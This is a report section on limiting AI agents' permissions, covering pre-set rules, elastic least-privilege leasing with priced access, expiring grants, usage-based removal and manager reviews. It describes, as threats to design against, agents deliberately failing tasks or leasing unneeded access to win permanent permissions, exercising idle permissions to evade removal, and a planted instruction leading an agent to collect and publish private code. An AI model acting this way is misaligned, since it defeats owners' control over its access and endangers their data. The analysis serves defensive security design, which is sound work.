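Users can also set limits before a task fails, but they have to stick to them. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, people who wrote rules in advance mostly chose "ask", then approved much of the overreach when the assistant asked. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. Yan later added participants to only the rule-writing group, but the gap was even larger without them, at 25.0 points.

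The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Participants spent an average of 129 seconds on permission decisions, including the time spent writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who reviewed everything. This difference could easily be due to chance. They also felt about as much in control as the other groups, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that rules protect people.

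A firm rule would clearly have worked better for reading private information. Both of the assistant's attempts to do this were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without disrupting the assigned tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Before the simulated day began, participants had also said whether the assistant should ever take particular actions. They later saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

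In the other categories, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required, because one rule covered every purchase or every message. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. This might produce better rules, but an agent could then obtain a standing rule by asking often enough.

### Elastic least privilege

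Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more flexible approach in October 2026, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline and pays for temporary access from a budget. The proposal has five parts:

- The baseline is what the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The envelope, which the agent's owner sets, is the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy.
- The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that the agent may never have, whatever its budget.
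- A lease is a grant that ends by itself after a set time. More powerful permissions have shorter leases.
- The budget pays for every minute of access beyond the baseline and refills steadily. If it runs out, the agent loses all its leases.

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of pricing access by risk to a 2004 proposal in which one token would have represented the risk of giving an average cleared employee access to one document for a day. Their version also shows the prices to the part of the agent that plans its actions, so the agent can choose a cheaper method or return a permission early.

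#### How the price rises

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. A multiplier increases the price as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already present)

In their example, the forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with all three could follow a planted instruction and publish private data. Having one part gives a multiplier of 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and having two gives 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

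| Permission | Cost per minute with no part present | With one part | With two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Write | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Administer | 9 | 13.5 | 27 |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent has leased. Suppose an agent has to repair a build in a public repository, and its baseline lets it read public comments. Those comments are untrusted input, so the multiplier is 1.5, and leasing permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second part of the combination and raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

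The system adds a surcharge for repeated requests, counting those it refused, and in the example this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. If the agent reads for six minutes before asking to write, the surcharge raises the combined cost of both permissions from 12 to about 14 units per minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and returns both permissions, so the total is about 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

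The example budget holds 600 units and gains 5 a minute, so this repair would hardly affect it. When a request would use more units than the budget can support, the system refers it to the owner for a decision.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which the agent receives a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. The ceiling prevents publication, even after the agent loses access to the repositories, because the system still counts the sensitive data the agent has read. The budget alone would have been weak protection, since an agent can copy a file in seconds.

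Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been tested beyond a short simulation, and its numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that every route to a resource goes through the system, although some tools keep their own credentials. Agents may also ignore the prices, since privilege labels alone did little to keep one model from eventually using powerful tools.

### Whether agents could manufacture demand

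Under this proposal, an agent can get temporary access within its envelope by asking and paying for it, so it has little reason to fail a task to get it. But the system proposes permanent access to the owner only when an agent has leased the same permission in enough of its recent tasks. If the owner adds the permission to the baseline, the agent no longer pays for it.

This rule could encourage agents to lease access they don't need. Suppose the threshold is six of the last ten tasks, and an agent needs write access in only three of them. It could reach the threshold by leasing write access for one minute in three other tasks. Even with a multiplier of 3, each lease would use 9 units, which the budget would regain in less than two minutes. If the agent spread the leases out, the surcharge for repeated requests would be small.

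The agent wouldn't need to plan this, because a habit of requesting write access just in case would produce the same record. Training could strengthen the habit if it penalised lease costs and also counted rewards from later tasks, because moving a permission into the baseline would remove the penalty. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using these costs in training. Developers who try this should make sure that an agent can't lower its costs by enlarging its baseline.

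As a safeguard, the proposal requires the owner to approve any change to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues say that repeated use should prompt a review but not decide its outcome, and that a permission that is safe for a few minutes may be unsafe to hold permanently. However, the owner also needs to know whether the tasks actually required the permission. Counting only the leases that the agent used would exclude idle ones, but it could still include leases used to make unnecessary changes. A better check would be to repeat a sample of the tasks without the permission. In this example, only three of the ten tasks would fail, well below the threshold.

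### Making failure less rewarding

Companies can also weaken the link between failure and wider access without knowing whether an agent is exploiting it. The practices below follow from the condition given earlier for when an agent benefits from failing, but no published study seems to have tested them for this purpose.

People can help an agent without widening its access. An engineer could push a one-line correction herself, run the blocked command, supply a copy of a file or point out a method that the agent's permissions already allow. In the earlier example, a failure had a 0.5 chance of leading to wider access, and the expected benefit made up for the failure after 40 later tasks. If people solved half of the cases that would have led to wider access in other ways, the chance would fall to 0.25 and it would take 80 tasks to make up for the failure.

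This works only if the company still counts the task as a failure for the agent. If the engineer finishes the job and the agent gets full credit, the agent loses nothing by failing, and even a small chance of wider access makes failure worthwhile.

The company can also compare the agent's failure rates before and after granting a permission, for example over 200 tasks in the month before and 200 in the month after. A useful permission should reduce failures on tasks that need it, so the failure rate on tasks that don't need it is more revealing.

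| Tasks | Failures before the grant | Failures after the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Need the new permission | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Don't need it | 36 of 180 | 18 of 180 |

The new permission can't have helped with the other 180 tasks, yet failures on them fell from 20 to 10 percent. The drop is probably too large to be chance, and it would fit an agent that had been deliberately failing tasks to gain access and now had less reason to. But people are most likely to grant access after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. The agent may also have received a software update or easier work.

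To allow for this, the company could look at similar agents that had a bad month but weren't given wider access. It could also choose a random starting date for requests that aren't urgent, so that grants don't always follow the worst periods. Neither method would catch an agent that fails a single task on purpose, because one extra failure would barely change the monthly rate.

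## Removing access that is no longer needed

Even a narrow, well-reviewed grant leaves an agent with permissions it no longer needs once the work is finished. The common mistakes listed in Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* include widening an agent's permissions after access errors without investigating, and never revoking the grants. A company can remove such permissions after a set time, when logs show no recent use, or when a manager reviews them and decides they should go.

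| Method | What triggers removal | What it misses | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A set time, or the end of the task | Grants with no end date, and excess during the lease | Work that outlasts the lease |
| Removal based on use | No recorded use for a set period | Unneeded permissions that the holder still uses | Rare but necessary work |
| Periodic review | A date in the calendar | Excess that the reviewer decides to keep | Work the reviewer doesn't know about |

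### Access that expires

Under just-in-time access, a person or agent holds few permissions until a task requires more. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* describes the usual process, which for an agent would work like this:

1. The agent requests a permission for a particular task and length of time.
2. A person or an automatic rule approves or refuses the request.
3. The access system issues a lease, so nobody has to remember to remove the permission.
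4. The system logs what the agent does with it.
5. When the task finishes or the time runs out, the system removes the permission. It may also change the password or delete the temporary account, so that a copied credential stops working.

The permission has to expire as well as the credential. AWS recommends credentials for agents that last 15 to 60 minutes, which limits how long a thief could use one. But as with GitHub's workflow tokens, each new credential carries the same access unless someone narrows the agent's role, so short-lived credentials alone do little about permission creep. AWS also recommends automatically removing elevated permissions when the operation or session ends, which does address permission creep.

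ISC2 (2025), an association of security professionals, published an account by someone who led a move to just-in-time access at an organisation with tens of thousands of servers and more than 10,000 users. Privileged access there had been permanent, and auditors had raised concerns. No organisation of that size seems to have published how many permissions its staff held before and after such a change, or how many tasks failed because access ran out. The case for expiry rests mostly on arithmetic, because cutting the time people keep each permission reduces the average excess in proportion.

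### How long a lease should last

The shortest possible lease is best by that arithmetic, which doesn't count the work of approving requests. An engineer at the invented company supervises agents that do twelve jobs a day, each of which needs write access for 50 minutes. She has to approve every lease, including renewals.

| Length of lease | Approvals per job | Approvals per day | Unneeded access per day, all jobs |
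|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 120 | None |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 48 | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 | 12 | 2 hours |
| 8 hours | 1 | 12 | 86 hours |

The 15-minute lease leaves as much unneeded access as the one-hour lease, because four of them also add up to an hour, and it takes four times as many approvals. Compared with one-hour leases, five-minute leases save two hours of unneeded access a day but require 108 more approvals. Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If the engineer tires in the same way, 70 of her 120 daily requests will arrive when she is least attentive. She may also get fed up and grant permanent write access, which would be worse than any lease in the table.

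In an account of the rollout at the software company Temporal, the author similarly advises against starting with mandatory approval, minimal permissions and time limits measured in minutes, because this "will not go smoothly". The author suggests first giving users what they want.

The engineer could avoid the trade-off by approving each job once and having the harness automatically renew a short-lived credential until the job ended or an hour had passed. This would require twelve approvals a day and leave almost no unneeded access, provided the harness can detect when a job has ended.

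A lease can also expire in the middle of a task. If an agent loses write access while moving records between two databases, some records may end up in both or in neither. The error looks like any other missing permission, so someone may respond with a longer or broader grant.

### Removal based on use

Cloud providers can compare the permissions an identity holds with records of what it has done. In AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, an administrator chooses a tracking period, such as the 90 days in an example from the AWS Security Blog. The tool then lists the roles, credentials and permissions that went unused in that period. When the feature launched, InfoQ (2023) reported that it could detect unused access to any service as a whole, but unused actions in only 200 services.

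According to AWS, the underlying records don't track individual actions on data, such as reading a file in a bucket. They could show that the program with the "s3:*" policy had never deleted a bucket, but not whether it had saved any files. The records for whole services also include refused attempts, so an agent that repeatedly tries and fails to open a database will appear to use the database service.

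Google's IAM recommender uses at most the last 90 days of permission usage. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, a machine-learning model then identifies unused permissions that the holder will probably need, for example because identities that use two particular permissions usually use a third. The recommender suggests removing the role or replacing it with one that fits better, and a person decides whether to accept the suggestion.

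Google Cloud's IAM recommender ignores any grant with a condition attached, including an end date. A one-year grant would therefore receive no recommendation, however little the agent used it. When the tool does suggest a replacement role, it may be a predefined one. Google regularly changes the permissions in these roles, so an agent's access can grow without anyone at the company using the agent approving it.

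Neither provider seems to have published how often customers follow this advice or how often doing so breaks something. Google Cloud says it can't guarantee that people will keep all the access they need.

Netflix automated the removal of unused permissions, which is the reverse of permission creep. McPeak, a security engineer there, argued that people could not work out least privilege by hand for so many changing applications. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, new applications started with a standard set of permissions, and a tool called RepoKid removed those they didn't use and restored them if it detected a failure. Applications that nobody used any more ended up with no permissions.

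#### Android's permission reset

Android does something similar on phones, but based on whether people use the app rather than whether the app uses each permission. Visontay and Jiang (2021) explain in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that Android 11 introduced a feature that withdraws an app's run-time permissions if nobody has used the app for a few months. Google began extending it to Android 6 through 10 in December 2021. It is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later, but users can turn it on for many apps built for earlier versions. Some apps are exempt, including active device-administration apps that companies use, and developers can ask users to switch it off for apps that work mainly in the background.

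In May 2021, Google reported on the Android Developers Blog (2021) that the system had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days. This probably counts copies of apps on individual phones, because Google's store contained far fewer different apps. Google gave no total for comparison, so the figure shows that the feature works on a large scale, but not what share of excess permissions it removes. The feature misses unneeded permissions in apps that people open every week, so a messaging app can keep access to the user's location for years without needing it.

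A mistaken reset does little harm on a phone. When the user opens the app, it asks for the permission again, and the user can grant it immediately. Cloud programs often run at night with nobody watching, and the person who later fixes a failure caused by a missing permission has many more permissions to choose from.

#### The yearly job

Removing permissions because they haven't been used can easily take away ones that are needed only rarely. Groll's doctoral thesis (2025) gives the example of a report that someone produces once a year.

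At the invented company, a program prepares the annual tax report on 10 January. It reads files in one bucket and writes to another, so it needs two permissions. By 10 April it has used neither for 90 days, and an administrator removes both. The following January, the program fails the night before the report is due. The administrator has moved to another team, nobody remembers which permissions the program had, and the engineer on call allows every S3 action on every bucket. By the earlier count for the company's 50 buckets, the program now has 150 permissions, although it needs only the original two.

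Removing the two permissions for 275 days prevented 2 × 275 = 550 days of unneeded access, counting each permission separately. If the new permissions also last 90 days before someone removes them, the 148 excess ones will add 148 × 90 = 13,320 days. The removal would then have produced about 24 times as much unneeded access as it prevented. If the engineer had restored only the original two permissions, the removal would have reduced unneeded access overall.

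The administrator could have prevented this by saving the old policy and attaching a note to the program saying where to find it. RepoKid's automatic rollback also restores the old permissions, so nobody has to choose a new grant under pressure. A longer usage record would also help. AWS keeps data on the use of whole services for at least 400 days, long enough to include the previous January's run. No published study seems to have counted how often such removals lead to broader grants.

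#### Permissions that an agent uses needlessly

An agent can also defeat this method by using permissions it doesn't need. If it holds 90 unneeded permissions and uses a different one each day, none of them goes unused for more than 90 days, so a tool with a 90-day tracking period would treat them all as necessary. This may take the agent a few seconds a day.

An agent can make unneeded permissions look active without intending to. Google's cloud counts checking whether one has a permission as using it. A harness that checked all of an agent's permissions before each task would therefore make them all look active, even if the agent never otherwise used them. An agent that needlessly used an administrator's tool after a brief outage, as in ToolPrivBench, would also make its access to that tool look active.

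Logs don't show whether an agent needed a permission it used, so the company would have to repeat a sample of tasks without that permission to find out. It would have to do the same to find unneeded leases.

### Periodic review by managers

A manager may know that an employee needs certain access for a yearly report, or that an employee who still uses an old database no longer has a work reason to. Many regulations and security standards therefore require organisations to review access regularly. At the University of Utah, for example, managers review their employees' accounts every four months and approve or remove access.

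In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) found through interviews that reviewing access is hard because reviewers need to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy, often for a very large number of permissions. They designed an interface called AuthzMap around these needs and had 340 participants compare it with two commercial systems on seven tasks. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five tasks but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another, so a better display seems to save time without improving reviewers' judgement much.

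#### How many permissions reviews remove

Reviewers remove very few permissions. Groll and three co-authors obtained data from a quarterly review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees, where 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. The reviewers kept 93.9 percent of the permissions, removed 1.2 percent, and made no decision on the other 4.8 percent.

That could mean the organisation had little excess left after earlier reviews. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, think it more likely that reviewers miss most of the excess. They asked ten specialists what share of permissions is excessive in medium-sized and large organisations, and the average answer was 22.8 percent. If this were true of the European organisation, its reviewers would have removed only about 5 percent of the excess. But the estimate rests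 on the specialists' opinions, and none of them was describing that organisation. Both research teams included employees of Nexis, which sells software for access reviews.

Groll's team found more direct evidence by checking individual decisions. They trained a model on each reviewer's choices, used the other reviewers' models to vote on every decision, and looked for permissions that a reviewer had kept but similar reviewers would probably have removed. In one application, the method flagged 33 such decisions, and experts at the companies involved confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a manager had rejected nearly all the permissions of two employees because they had left the company, but a system administrator who didn't know this had kept four others. The researchers had set the method to flag only the most suspicious cases, so 30 is a minimum and a poor guide to the total.

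Reviewers have two reasons to keep a permission when they are unsure whether it is needed. Somebody once approved it, presumably for a reason. Like administrators, reviewers can also expect complaints if they remove a permission that is still needed, but probably not if they keep an unnecessary one.

#### Whether a different default helps

Baumer and colleagues tested whether preselected answers would change these decisions. They asked 102 students to accept or reject 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a page of instructions gave the students enough information to judge every one. One group started with every permission marked "accept", another with every permission marked "reject", and a third with nothing marked.

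| Starting answer | Permissions removed, out of 160 | Excess among the permissions kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 66.1 | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 77.2 | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Starting from "reject" led people to remove more permissions, but it didn't make them more accurate, because they also removed more of the permissions the department needed. Starting from "accept" barely changed the number removed, perhaps because people already lean towards leaving things as they are.

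Even the students with no preselected answers kept too many permissions, although nobody could complain about a wrong removal. They removed about 42 percent, far more than the 1.2 percent removed in the real review. The comparison is loose, since half of the permissions on their list were excessive and they knew exactly what each team did. Still, it suggests that reviewers will remove many permissions when they have clear information and no complaints to fear.

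Forcing reviewers to think harder can backfire. One specialist told Baumer's team that when a system required a written note for each permission, a reviewer typed question marks into every box.

Reviews may still be worth the time they take. The students averaged about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, the European organisation's reviewers would have spent around 156 hours on the 68,003 decisions they completed, or roughly ten minutes for each permission removed. That is little time to spend if even a few of the 887 removed permissions were dangerous. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* argues that reviews add less where software already grants and removes access automatically, so a company could focus them on permissions with no end date and no reliable record of use.

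### What outlasts an agent's task

The harness can detect when an agent's task is over, whereas an employee's need for access has no obvious daily end. A company can therefore end the agent's access when the task ends, which leaves less to review. AWS's guidance for agents separates the role that an agent's software runs under from the credentials for a single task. These credentials soon expire and can be limited to the permissions the task needs. But if someone fixes an access error by widening the role, the added permission remains available to later tasks.

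Some access also persists outside the role. Saved rules can outlast the task because a Codex rule has no field for an expiry date and Claude Code's auto mode suspends only the broadest rules. A refresh token can also outlast the task. It lets a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so although an access token may expire after an hour, a client that keeps its refresh token can renew access for weeks or months. Ending the task properly also means revoking the refresh token and deleting or reviewing any rules saved during the task.

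Shared accounts are harder to clean up. If ten agents use one account and each needs five permissions that the others don't, the account holds 50, and each agent has 45 it doesn't need. The logs show all 50 in regular use, so a company that removes only unused permissions won't remove any. A manager who reviews the account will also conclude, correctly, that at least one agent needs each permission. The company has to give each agent its own identity before either method can identify that agent's 45 excess permissions.

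Few organisations seem to have reached that stage. Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 43 percent said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools. Only 22 percent had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9 percent let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who deployed it.

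Syskit benefits from making the problem look serious. Its survey also covered only reviews before deployment, so it can't show how often anyone removes an agent's permissions later. The respondents' confidence is another reason for caution, since 83 percent said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4 percent could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour.

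AWS advises companies to check agents' roles for unused access every quarter. An agent that does 200 tasks a day will complete about 18,000 tasks between checks, and any of those tasks could use a permission that somebody added to fix a single failure.
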